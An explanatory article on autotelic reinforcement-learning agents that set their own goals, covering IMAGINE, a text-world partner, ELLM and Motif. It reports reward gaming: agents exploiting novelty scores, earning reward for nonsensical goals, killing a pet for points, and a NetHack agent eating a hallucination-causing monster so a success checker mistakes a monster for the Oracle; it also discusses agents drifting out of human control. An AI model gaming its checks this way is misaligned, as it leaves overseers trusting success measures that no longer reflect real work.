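# Agents that set their own goals in words, with a language model proposing what to try next

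## Agents that choose their own goals, and what a language model adds

An autotelic agent, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end), is an artificial agent that generates, selects and practises its own goals. The idea comes from developmental robotics, which models how children learn. Researchers later brought it into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In 2020 researchers built an autotelic agent whose goals were short sentences, and by 2023 several groups were using large language models to generate the sentences. Most people who build these agents want a machine that keeps learning skills without an engineer writing each task. Their work also bears on the harder question of how much of the choice still comes from people when a machine picks a goal that nobody assigned.

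### From one reward to many goals

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) ran their agents in a simulated kitchen with things like a potato, an apple, a knife, a fridge and an oven. The agent read a short text about what was in front of it and answered with a command such as "open the fridge" or "take the knife". It had 143 possible commands and 25 steps per attempt.

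An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem has a set of states (where everything in the kitchen is), a set of actions (the commands), a rule for how actions change states, and one reward function, which returns a number for every step. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action from the current state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. If the reward function returns 1 only when the potato is sliced, the agent learns to fetch the knife and cut the potato, and gets no reward for learning anything else. To get a baked apple, the designer has to write a second reward function and train again.

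The usual solution is to give the agent a set of goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact code that represents it, paired with a reward function that measures progress towards it. "Slice the potato" and "put the apple in the fridge" each have their own code and reward function. A single policy can serve both goals if it takes the goal as an input alongside the state. This is called a goal-conditioned policy. When the agent is holding the knife and the potato is on the counter, the policy should output "slice the potato" for the first goal and "put down the knife" for the second. The goals an agent can represent make up its goal space, and an agent that receives its goal as a sentence is called a language-conditioned agent.

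Early in training, nearly every attempt fails. For example, the agent tries to slice the potato but ends up putting it in the fridge. It gets zero reward, and a standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the episode. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed storing such an attempt a second time under a goal it did reach, here "put the potato in the fridge", so that it counts as a success. This relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects only what the agent does, not how the kitchen responds, so the record of events stays valid under any goal.

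Andrychowicz and colleagues showed the effect on a deliberately simple puzzle. The agent sees a row of n bits, flips one per step, and has to match a random target row, with a penalty at every step until it does. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for rows of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it easily solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have about a quadrillion possible states, too many for blind search to have a realistic chance. Relabelling requires a way to work out which goals a given state satisfies. This was trivial in their robot-arm experiments, because the goal was a position in space and the program could read off where the box had landed. In a kitchen where the goals are sentences, a person or program has to look at the episode and write a sentence describing the goal it achieved.

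### Letting the agent pick

So far, the designer chooses the goals. To make the agent autotelic, the designer removes the reward from the environment and puts a goal generator inside the agent. In each cycle, the agent looks at the kitchen, picks a goal, acts on it, stores and relabels what happened, computes its own reward, and updates both its policy and its rule for picking goals.

Colas and colleagues, in the 2020 survey, call any agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if it only chooses from a list that engineers wrote and they also wrote every reward function. They report that engineers had fixed the goal space in advance in most of the systems they reviewed. On their reading, even Agent57 qualifies if its selection step is counted as part of the agent. In that step, the program picks a weight that balances two kinds of reward at the start of each training episode.

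The standard way to make an agent prefer one goal to another is intrinsic motivation, a psychological term for doing something for the satisfaction in it rather than for an outside reward. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with two students, one doing mathematics homework out of interest, the other for the grade. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) linked the idea to curiosity and spontaneous exploration and classified the ways of computing it. Some formulas reward the agent for what it finds out, such as when it opens a cupboard whose contents it predicted wrongly. Others reward it for gaining control, which means getting better at goals it has set, and autotelic agents rely on these.

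*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) objects that such formulas are only an approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation. It points out that in theories of creativity, the term means a real interest in the task, or even reshaping the task to enjoy it more, whereas these agents only get an incentive to favour certain solutions. The objection to the term seems right, but it doesn't affect how the agents work.

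The most useful of the control formulas is learning progress. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, define it as the recent change in the agent's probability of succeeding at a task. In its simplest form it is the absolute difference between the recent success rate on a goal and the rate some time earlier. With invented figures for the kitchen:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress |
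|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Slice the potato | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Cook a five-course dinner | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Draw a red apple from a mixed bag without looking | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Bake the apple | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

An agent that follows learning progress works on the potato now, leaves the fridge alone because it has nothing left to learn there, and returns to the dinner once its attempts start to succeed. Its measured progress determines its curriculum, the order in which it attempts goals. Designers measure change rather than difficulty because a rule that favored medium difficulty would send the agent to the bag of apples forever, even though its 50% success rate there is pure chance. Because the measure uses the absolute value of the change, the agent also returns to the apple it is forgetting how to bake. The weakness is that the agent needs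 a history of attempts on a goal before it can measure progress, and Zhang and colleagues concede that no one can evaluate every task when there are infinitely many.

### Why put goals into words

Most earlier goal-conditioned agents had concrete goals, either coordinates or an image that the camera view should match. An image is an awkward goal because it specifies the light from the window, which the agent can't control, as well as the position of a potato, which it can. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the colour of the sky, which should not count for or against an agent trying to reach the garden. A goal written as a sentence can omit such details.

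An agent can also recombine parts of sentences to form new goals. If it knows "slice the potato" and "bake the apple", it can form "bake the potato", even if it has never seen a potato baked. These goals can fall outside the range of those it has already encountered, whereas the other ways of generating goals that Colas and colleagues reviewed in 2020 stayed within that range. Some of the agent's skill carries over to the new goals. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) cites agents that had learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on a table, and could then grasp green objects without further training.

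People can also read goals written in words. A designer can look through a list of them and see what an agent has been doing, which is hopeless with a list of vectors. This matters a lot to anyone trying to find out where the goals came from.

Stating goals in words also has drawbacks. Grammar allows "slice the fridge" as well as "slice the potato", and Teodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with worded goals has to avoid wasting effort on many impossible ones. Details of fine movements, such as how hard to grip a wet potato, can barely be put into words.

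### Too many goals worth nothing

An agent with a good learning rule and a rich goal space never runs out of goals, which is a problem because learning progress measures only what the agent can learn, not what is worth learning. The agent can learn to put the potato on the left of the shelf, then on the right, then on the right with the apple behind it. Each goal is new and learnable, and for a while each shows real learning progress. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations indefinitely.

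Researchers have tried many ways of rewarding agents for novelty. Rewarding novelty in raw perception fails quickly, because leaves moving in the wind or static on a television are always new. Agents find subtler ways to exploit more sophisticated measures. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that satisfy a novelty score with masses of trivial solutions that differ only superficially. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conclude that hand-written formulas consistently miss what makes a task interesting. Many past failures support this conclusion but don't prove it.

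There is also reason to think a formula would never have been enough. In their survey, Colas and colleagues say that open-ended agents should produce behaviour that people find interesting, so people have to judge it. If that is the standard, the agent needs some information about what interests people.

Language models looked like an easy way to give agents a sense of what people find interesting. People write about what interests them and what bores them, so a model that has learned to predict their writing might have picked up the difference. In their 2022 essay on culture, Colas and colleagues had already described language models as imperfect models of human culture that could supply goals to an autotelic agent. Knowing that knives are found in kitchens shortens a search, but they also saw that inherited beliefs can steer a learner away from something good. Their example is astronomy,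 where cultural support for an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one. Researchers largely took it on trust that models have absorbed what people find interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) notes that nobody had tested this by directly comparing models' goal choices with people's.

### What the language model does

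A language model can take over any of four jobs in the autotelic cycle, and designs differ mainly in which ones they give it.

1. It can propose goals. The model reads about the kitchen and about what the agent can already do, and writes the next goal: "serve the baked apple with slices of potato".
2. It can describe what the agent achieved. The model reads the record of an episode and writes "put the potato in the fridge", which is relabelling without a human to supply the sentences.
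3. It can judge success. Given the record and a goal, the model answers whether the agent reached it, and so acts as the reward function.
4. It can choose among candidates. Given twenty goals within the agent's reach, the model picks the ones worth practising. When designers ask it which tasks people would find novel and worthwhile, they call it a model of interestingness.

Colas and colleagues gave ChatGPT the first three jobs in their kitchen. In the first version of *OMNI*, the model had only the fourth, and ordinary statistics supplied the estimates of learning progress. A silly proposal wastes one attempt, but a wrong verdict on success is worse because the agent keeps a sequence of commands that leaves the potato whole and treats it as the way to slice a potato. In both designs, a separate policy picks the individual commands.

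### How people get into the goals

A human prior is an expectation or preference that an agent gets from human writing, human feedback or its designers, rather than from its own experience in the world. It can reach the agent by five routes.

A language model's suggestions depend partly on its pretraining text, the books, forums and websites, including recipes, from which it learned to predict language. Developers then train the model on human feedback, adjusting it towards answers that people rate highly. This later training may shift its suggestions in ways that have little to do with what people write about kitchens. Zhang and colleagues propose using such training deliberately, by having people correct the model's judgements about what is interesting.

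The standing instruction is the fixed text that sets the overall aim for the agent or the goal generator. In *OMNI* it includes the aim "to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible", which does not come from the agent. Examples in the prompt also influence the goals, but are easier to overlook. When Colas and colleagues replaced eleven plain example goal descriptions with eleven more elaborate ones, their agents discovered more varied and more abstract goals.

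Last, people design the world and its commands, such as a kitchen with a knife and a "slice" command. The more complex goals that ChatGPT proposed in that kitchen all amounted to preparing a recipe, which Colas and colleagues attribute to the kitchen's narrow range of possibilities. They may well be right, but a model trained on human writing about kitchens would presumably lean towards recipes anyway, and testing one kitchen can't separate the two explanations. An experimenter can quickly rewrite a prompt or rebuild a world and see what changes, but can't remove the human writing from a language model, because there would be no model without it.

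### Standing objectives and proposed goals

Arguments about the risks of advanced AI depend partly on whether a system would have goals that its deployers did not give it. An autotelic agent is usually a poor example, because people set its standing objective and it works out only the goals beneath that. Suppose the kitchen agent proposes hiding the knife in the oven. Nobody assigned that goal, but the designers told the agent to learn as many different skills as it could, and hiding the knife is one way to do so. To support the worry that systems will have goals of their own, an experiment would have to show an agent adopting an overall aim that nobody supplied, or dropping the one it had. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) contrasts an earlier language agent, whose design included an explicit step for generating tasks, with its own agent, Eko, which gets no prompt to generate tasks, experiment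 or play. Whatever Eko takes up is better evidence on this point, although its pretraining text and the design of its world remain possible influences. A proposed goal can still do harm when the standing objective is unchanged, since "learn many skills" rules out very little. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* suggests that a more authentic intrinsic motivation could draw agents towards tasks far from what people ask of them, and potentially out of human control.

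## IMAGINE: new goals made by recombining known sentences

The first of the nine cases did not use a language model. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) described IMAGINE, an agent that learns short sentences about its own behaviour and swaps words between them to form goals it has never heard. Pretrained language models such as GPT-2 already existed, but the team deliberately left them out because they wanted to model a child, who starts out knowing neither the language nor what can be done with the things in the room.

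### A small world and a partner who describes it

IMAGINE controls a hand that moves around a flat square in a simulated world called Playground and can grasp and release objects. Each scene has three objects, drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Each object is red, blue or green. An animal grows if the hand brings it food or water, a plant grows only with water, and furniture never grows. A grammar with three verbs ("go", "grasp" and "grow") generates 256 sentences, which are all the goals the designers count as achievable.

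Colas and colleagues use a hand-written program, which they call the social partner, to play the part of a parent. They withheld 64 of the 256 sentences from it for testing, leaving 192. The withheld sentences include every sentence about growing a specific kind of plant, such as a cactus, while its remaining sentences still cover growing animals such as lions and pigs.

A round of learning starts when the agent picks a goal sentence. In the very first rounds it knows none, so its policy gets random numbers instead. The partner then puts what the goal needs on the square, such as a red cat for "grasp red cat" or food or water for a "grow" goal, and fills the remaining places with random objects. The agent acts, and at the end the partner lists every sentence in its repertoire that fits the final scene, for example "you grasp red door". The agent drops the "you" and stores "grasp red door"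 as a known goal.

The agent learns its reward function from these descriptions. Each description is a positive example, a scene together with a sentence that is true of it. Each known goal that the partner did not mention is a negative example, which is safe only because this partner never leaves anything out. A neural network turns the sentence into 100 numbers and scores each object against it. If rᵢ is the score of object i, between 0 and 1, the reward for goal g in scene s is:

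R(s, g) = 1 if rᵢ > 0.5 for at least one object, and 0 otherwise.

The same network scores every object, so what it learns about "red" from a cat also applies to a door.

Next the agent forms new sentences by recombining the known ones and trains its policy on both. Half the goals it sets itself are known and half are imagined. All its rewards come from its own reward function, which it also uses to relabel stored experience. For each stored step, it checks 40 candidate goals and, half the time, trains on one that the scene satisfies.

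### Swapping words

To make a new sentence, IMAGINE finds two known sentences that differ in exactly one word and treats those two words as interchangeable. In a kitchen, "cut the apple" and "pick the apple" make "cut" and "pick" equivalent, so an agent that also knows "cut the parsley" can form "pick the parsley". In Playground, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" equivalent, so "grasp green tree" becomes "grow green tree", which the agent can achieve with water.

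The rule ignores meaning. If the agent has heard "examine the fridge", "examine the parsley" and "open the fridge", the rule treats "fridge" and "parsley" as equivalent and produces "open the parsley". Colas and colleagues gave this as an example of nonsense when they looked back at IMAGINE in 2023. The rule also hardly restricts where in a sentence words can be swapped. "Go left" and "go top" make "left" and "top" interchangeable, so "go bottom left" becomes "go bottom top".

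The rule produced 136 new sentences from all 192 training sentences. These included 56 of the 64 test goals (87.5%). The other eight test goals all contain "flower", which the partner never used, so swapping words couldn't produce them. Of the 80 new sentences outside the test set, 12 were garbled, such as "grasp red blue thing", and 68 were grammatical but impossible, mostly about growing furniture, food or water. Colas and colleagues put the achievable share at 45%, though 56 out of 136 is 41%. The count is also a little strict, since it treats "go right top" as impossible even though its meaning is clear.

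IMAGINE doesn't filter out impossible goals. When the agent draws "grow red lamp", the partner sets out a red lamp and something to feed it, such as water, and the agent may well carry the water to the lamp. The lamp doesn't grow, so the reward function returns 0 if it has learned what "grow" means, and the agent tries again the next time it draws that sentence. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child trying to feed a doll.

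When random strings of words were mixed in with their goals, the agents spent less time on the interactions that the partner had described. As future work, the IMAGINE paper proposes training several reward functions and discarding any goal on which they disagree, on the theory that they should agree on a meaningful sentence.

### What imagining goals changed

By the end of training, the agent succeeded in 95% of attempts on the training goals. On the test goals, it succeeded in 76% if it had imagined goals during training and 51% if it had not, averaged over ten runs.

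Plants show where the gain came from. An agent that has only heard about growing animals brings a plant food or water equally often, as it would for a lion, and fails about half the time because plants grow only with water. Its reward function does better, because a growing plant looks much like a growing animal. Once the agent starts setting itself goals like "grow green tree", it gets a reward when it brings water and none when it brings food, so it gradually switches to water. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity Driven Exploration* (2020) noted that it is easier to learn a reward function that copes with new goals than a policy that does, so the reward function can train the policy.

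In a separate check, the reward function's F1 score was 0.98 on training goals but only 0.64 on test goals, which were new sentences. F1 has a maximum of 1, and both missed successes and false alarms lower it.

Colas and colleagues also varied how the agent imagined goals:

- An oracle that imagined exactly the 64 test goals, with no nonsense, did about as well as the swap rule.
- An agent that lost half its imagined sentences at random still improved. On growing plants it did as well with the sentences it had lost as with those it had kept, so practice on one plant helped with others.
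- With an extra random string of words for every imagined sentence outside the test set, the improvement was no longer statistically detectable.
- Random strings alone gave no improvement in success on the test goals.

The gain also depended on the policy handling objects one at a time. A policy that took in the whole scene at once scored 15% with imagination and 17% without.

To measure exploration, they counted how often certain interactions happened over 600 episodes, whether or not the agent was aiming for them. Imagining goals raised the count for interactions in the test set. It also raised the count for a second set, bringing food or water to furniture and to other supplies, but only with methods that imagined goals outside the test set. The second result is close to circular, because an agent that sets itself the goal of growing a lamp will take water to lamps. It has some value as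 evidence that the agent tries more things, but food and water never make furniture or supplies grow.

### Whose goals were they?

The agent built its goals entirely from words its partner used, and the designers had chosen all of those words, including the three verbs, the objects, the colours and the category names. The agent imagined 56 achievable goals without being told them, which is a real achievement for such a simple rule, but the designers had already written all 56 and hidden them from it. The only goals it imagined that the designers had not listed were impossible to achieve.

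The partner influences the agent's goals as well as its vocabulary. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that the partner guides which goals the agent learns to represent by describing some interactions and not others, although it gives the agent no incentive to pursue one goal over another. Where it can, the partner also makes each goal reachable by putting the right objects in the scene, which would be exhausting for a person to do in a real kitchen.

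The agent needed less description than it got in the main experiment. Agents that imagined goals and had a partner for a random 10% of episodes did as well on the test goals as agents that didn't imagine goals but always had a partner. They did better when the same amount of description came in the first 10% of training. So a person might be able to provide the descriptions, though the experiment used a program throughout.

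The NeurIPS referees for *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity Driven Exploration* (2020) mostly worried about scale. They thought 256 sentences were very few, and one asked whether someone would have to write a grammar for each new setting. The meta-review called the paper's environment, Playground, "quite simplistic" but accepted the paper. Another referee wanted a realistic case in which a person could say what the agent had done but not whether it had reached its goal. The paper's best answer is that describing an outcome afterwards is easier than giving instructions when nobody knows in advance what is possible. That is fair for an unfamiliar world, but Playground's designers knew everything that was possible in it.

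In 2023, Colas and colleagues wrote that in their simulated kitchen, their own earlier method would produce only nonsense or goals already on a list of 69 that they had written by hand.

### The partner in a text world

Playground's language described the positions, sizes and colours in a scene. In a 2022 essay that reported no experiments, Teodorescu and colleagues argued for moving such agents into worlds made entirely of text, where it is much easier to check a goal stated in words against what the agent observes. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran experiments that put an agent in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text simulation based on elementary-school science, and tracked its progress towards freezing and boiling water. The agent had 30 steps per attempt and about 800 commands to choose from at each step, many of which did nothing useful.

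A goal here is a phrase from the room's description, such as "a substance called water". The agent reaches it when the phrase appears word for word in the current description, so it doesn't need to learn a reward function. Some goals are hard to reach. For example, if the kitchen contains no steam, the agent has to make some before steam can appear in the description. The partner had a list of 14 such goals and named any that the agent had achieved during an attempt.

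This agent chose only among goals it had already achieved, whereas IMAGINE made up new ones. The basic version chose each goal with equal probability. The best version used a bell-shaped weighting that favoured goals with a success rate near 50%. It also took five random actions after an attempt and sometimes went straight on to a second goal. It scored 87 out of 100, compared with 78 for an agent that had the same extra exploration but chose goals with equal probability. On the hard goals, which require getting water first, the scores were 76 and 55, but the size of that gain is very uncertain because the spreads were around 40 points. Teodorescu and colleagues suggest choosing goals by learning progress as a next step.

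What the partner chose to describe mattered far more:

| What the partner described | Score, all goals | Score, hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Only goals on its list of 14 | 72 | 51 |
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Every goal achieved, of any kind | 0 | 0 |
| Only its list, but the agent also got 100 nonsense goals to pursue | 68 | 42 |

Without descriptions, the agent learned only when it happened to hit the goal it was aiming for. That was rare: an agent acting at random for 800,000 steps never reached a hard goal. (The agent in this comparison also had a simpler memory, which may account for some of the drop.)

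The partner that described everything failed for the opposite reason. Its agent accumulated about 50,000 goals, many of them about nested containers, and almost never practised the 14 that the partner was meant to teach. Teodorescu and colleagues tested only those 14, so the agent may have learned other goals despite scoring zero. They conclude that feedback must be "relevant to the goals the social peer wants to instill in the agent". IMAGINE's partner, which Colas and colleagues called exhaustive, was also selective in this sense. It reported every true sentence on a list of 192 but nothing outside that list, such as whether the lamp was slightly to the left of the cat.

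The nonsense goals did surprisingly little harm. Of the 114 goals the agent received, 100 were "a substance called" followed by an invented word, yet its score of 68 was not significantly different from the basic agent's 72. An agent looking for a substance that doesn't exist still opens the freezer and turns on the tap, and it learns about water from the partner's description of what it did. Random strings had spoiled IMAGINE's results on test goals, probably because its imagined sentences had to teach the agent to carry out instructions it had never heard, which practising gibberish can't do.

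In both systems, a readable list shows what people contributed: 192 sentences in one and 14 phrases in the other. Teodorescu and colleagues suggested having a pretrained language model do the partner's work, and Colas and colleagues did this later in 2023. The agent then no longer needed anyone to tell it the word "flower", but readers could no longer find what people had contributed in a list.

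## ELLM: a language model suggests goals that a game-playing agent is rewarded for reaching

ELLM, short for Exploring with LLMs, gets its goals from a pretrained language model, so nobody has to teach it a vocabulary first. Du, Watkins and colleagues, including Cédric Colas, who had led the work on IMAGINE, described it in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023). They designed it for agents that practise before anyone gives them a task. They wanted goals that are varied, make sense in the world (chopping a tree rather than drinking one), and fit the agent's current situation (chopping a tree only when one is in view).

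### From a scene to a reward

Each step of practice goes like this:

1. A program called the state captioner turns the scene into text. It reads the simulator's internal record and fills in a template with the objects in view, the agent's inventory and any need such as hunger.
2. The language model reads this text, together with a list of verbs the agent can use, and answers the question "What do you do?" with a few short goals.
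3. The agent's policy picks an action.
4. A second program, the transition captioner, describes what the agent just did, for example "chop tree".
5. A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns the description and each suggested goal into vectors, and the agent gets a reward if the description is close enough to one of the goals.

If E(c) is the vector for the description c and E(g) the vector for the goal g, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

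sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

Two identical phrases have a similarity of 1. With suggested goals g₁ to gₖ and a threshold T that the designers set, the reward is:

r = maxᵢ sim(c, gᵢ) if this maximum is above T, and 0 otherwise.

Before computing the reward, the program removes every goal the agent has already reached in the current episode. When Du and colleagues dropped this rule, their agents just repeated a few easy goals.

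Suppose the agent is facing a tree, with a cow and some water nearby, and the model suggests "chop tree", "attack cow" and "drink water". With an invented threshold of 0.9 and invented similarities, four actions in a row would earn the following:

| Action | Closest remaining goal | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink tree | Drink water | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chop tree | Chop tree | 1 | 1 |
| Chop tree again | Attack cow | 0.4 | 0 |
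| Attack cow | Attack cow | 1 | 1 |

Neither the language model nor the agent commits to a single goal. Du and colleagues trained one version of the agent that receives the suggestions and another that never sees them, and the two did about equally well during practice. They suspect that the second agent infers from the scene what is likely to earn a reward. Even the first agent receives the whole list as a single string and earns a reward for any item on it. ELLM therefore has a goal generator, but it is autotelic only if the language model counts as part of the agent.

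### Crafter

Du and colleagues first tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player sees a 9-by-7 section of a 64-by-64 map, according to *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or placing a table. Some depend on others, and *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the longest chain has eight levels and ends with collecting a diamond.

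The original game has 17 actions, including an all-purpose "do" that means "attack" in front of a zombie and "eat" in front of a plant. Du and colleagues thought this gave the agent too much help, so they replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, for a total of 260 actions. Many of these make no sense, such as "drink furnace". They also made the game easier by strengthening the agent's attacks and reducing the wood needed for a table. The methods ranked in the same order without these two changes.

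The language model was Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021. During practice, ELLM unlocked about 6 of the 22 achievements per episode. An oracle that suggested only valid goals and computed its rewards exactly unlocked 9, while three methods that reward novelty all stayed below 3. Two of them, RND and APT, reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The third, Novelty, rewards any action in front of the right object once per episode, including "drink tree" in front of a tree. It is the most informative comparison because ELLM also rewards worded goals, each only once, so most of the gap between them probably comes from the language model's choice of goals. The oracle knew every valid goal and still missed 13 achievements, which suggests that a better choice of goals would have helped ELLM only to a limited extent.

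Codex's suggestions were far from perfect:

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and possible at that moment | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Sensible, but not possible at that moment | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Nonsensical | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible under the game's rules | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

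Many of the impossible goals were reasonable ideas that Crafter doesn't support, such as building a house. The nonsensical goals were more harmful, because the program counts an action as a success whenever the agent tries it in front of the right object. For example, an agent that faces grass and chooses "mine grass" is rewarded. Nearly a third of the rewarded goals were nonsensical, but ELLM still unlocked at least twice as many achievements as the novelty methods.

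Du and colleagues then gave the agents specific tasks. Further training the policy an agent had already learned worked badly for every method, and agents often forgot even how to move around. Training a new agent and letting the earlier policy choose half of its exploratory moves worked better. Results varied a lot between tasks and runs, but only ELLM had some success on all seven tasks, which ranged from attacking a cow to mining stone.

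### Tidying a house

In Housekeep, a simulated robot has to put misplaced objects where they belong, and crowdworkers' answers determine the right place for each object. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. The robot's actions are moving, turning, looking up or down, and picking up or putting down objects, so the language model's goals resemble the actions much less than they do in Crafter.

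For each pair of object and location, the program asked text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, whether the object belonged there. The program accepted the goal if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". The model rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places, but accepted 86%, 88%, 50% and 67% of the right ones in the four rooms. Some of its mistakes were matters of taste, such as whether a vase belongs on the living-room table.

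ELLM put more objects in the right place than the other methods in three of the four rooms. Its lead was largest in the first two, where the language model's answers agreed best with the crowdworkers', as one would expect if the model's common sense explains the result. This also means the experiment measures how well the robot learns other people's ideas about tidiness, which suits a cleaning robot but doesn't show an agent finding anything new.

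### What the prompt contributed

Du and colleagues present ELLM as a way to guide agents without a person in the loop. Nobody intervenes during training, but people wrote the prompt, which contained two example scenes with seven example goals. Six of those seven make up most of the ten sensible goals that earned the agent a reward.

They checked whether this mattered by writing a second prompt with only two example goals. The agent did about as well in practice, even though the share of sensible suggestions fell from 65% to 34% and more than half of the rewarded goals were nonsensical. Apparently the agent can still do well when many of the suggestions are bad. The new prompt also had nine written instructions, including one to use knowledge of Minecraft and one that ruled out undesirable goals such as "eat skeleton". So the experiment shows that the agent doesn't need all seven examples,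 but not how it would do with little human guidance.

The language model also never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which a player needs before mining stone, so the agent got no reward for a skill that many later achievements depend on. Du and colleagues propose telling the model what the agent has already achieved, or adding a reward for novelty, so that the agent might find such skills anyway.

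### The captioner sets the limit

A better language model would fix some of this, but the agent can earn a reward only for what the captioner can describe. One of the seven Crafter tasks was to plant two saplings in a row, and the captioner cannot describe a row. If the language model suggested planting a row, the closest caption the agent could get would be "place plant", which it would also get for planting a single sapling. The reward function would therefore either never reward planting a row or give the same reward for a single sapling.

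In Crafter, the descriptions came from the labels on the agent's actions. A simulator can easily supply these labels, but a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have them. To test a less reliable captioner, Du and colleagues trained one on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones, and lowered the threshold to 0.5 because people phrase things differently. The captioner missed 11% of achievements on average and every case of "chop grass", because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, rather than the chopping. The agent was also rewarded for things it hadn't done. If it chopped a tree, it was likely to get the reward for chopping grass as well, because the two phrases share a word.

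The agent's performance dropped with this captioner but stayed fairly good over three runs. The program still used the simulator to check which actions had succeeded, so this was an easier test than a real kitchen. Du and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments, collecting demonstrations or writing a reward function by hand might take less work than training a captioner.

### Motif: preferences with no goal stated

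It is often easier to judge a situation than to propose a goal. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to NetHack, a dungeon game. The game shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", and these messages serve as captions.

Klissarov and colleagues collected screens from agents that they had trained to maximize the game's score. They then showed Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, about 500,000 pairs of messages and asked which one was the better sign of progress. The model could also choose neither. From these answers they trained a reward function r, using the rule that the probability of preferring screen a to screen b should be:

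P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If the language model usually prefers "The door opens." to "It's solid stone.", training raises the reward for the first message. Once the reward function is trained, the agent learns from it without needing the language model. The program sets rewards below the median to zero and divides each remaining reward by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, so the second open door earns an eighth as much as the first. Without this division, the agent got stuck trying to reach armour and weapons that its available actions didn't let it use.

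With ELLM, the language model has to name a goal and the agent has to match it. Motif only needs the model to rank messages, so the agent can earn reward for a message that hints at progress. For example, Llama 2 ranks opening a door highly. Opening a door achieves little in itself but often leads to progress, and the ranking saves the agent from having to learn this from much later results. This may explain much of Motif's success, although Llama 2 also had a less helpful preference for long messages.

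An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. On tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents using Motif made substantial progress, while those trained on the task reward alone, or on novelty, had no success.

Although the agent had no stated goal, Klissarov and colleagues' usual prompt told the language model to prefer agents that maximize the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. This makes the agent's high score a bit less surprising. Without that instruction, the agent still played well, though clearly worse. Llama 2 had plainly learned about NetHack from its training text, since it could describe the game's history and aim in detail. An older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, wrongly described NetHack as a first-person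 shooter.

### Changing the sentence changes the agent

Because the preferences come from a prompt, a designer can change the agent's behaviour by editing a sentence. Klissarov and colleagues tried three variations and compared each with the prompt that had no hints:

| Instruction to the language model | Result |
|---|---|
| Prefer collecting gold | 106% more gold |
| Prefer going down the dungeon | 17% more descents |
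| Prefer combat | 150% more kills |

The instructions had side effects. Players start NetHack with a pet, and agents trained on the game's score killed it in 99% of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from taking kills that the agent could have made. Agents trained on Motif's usual reward killed it in 33% of games, with large differences between runs. Klissarov and colleagues interpret the lower rate as human intuition carrying over from the model. But when they told the model to prefer combat with monsters, without mentioning the pet, the message about attacking the pet was among those that rose most in its ranking.

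### The hallucinated Oracle

In the hardest task, the agent gets a reward for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. No one had reported real progress on this task without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward and the task reward combined, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games, yet it almost never left the first level.

The agent had found another way to succeed. It survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then kills and eats it. While the effect lasts, other monsters appear as random characters, so the agent finds one, avoids attacking it and tries to stay alive. Eventually the monster may look like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success counts the task as done because it checks appearance.

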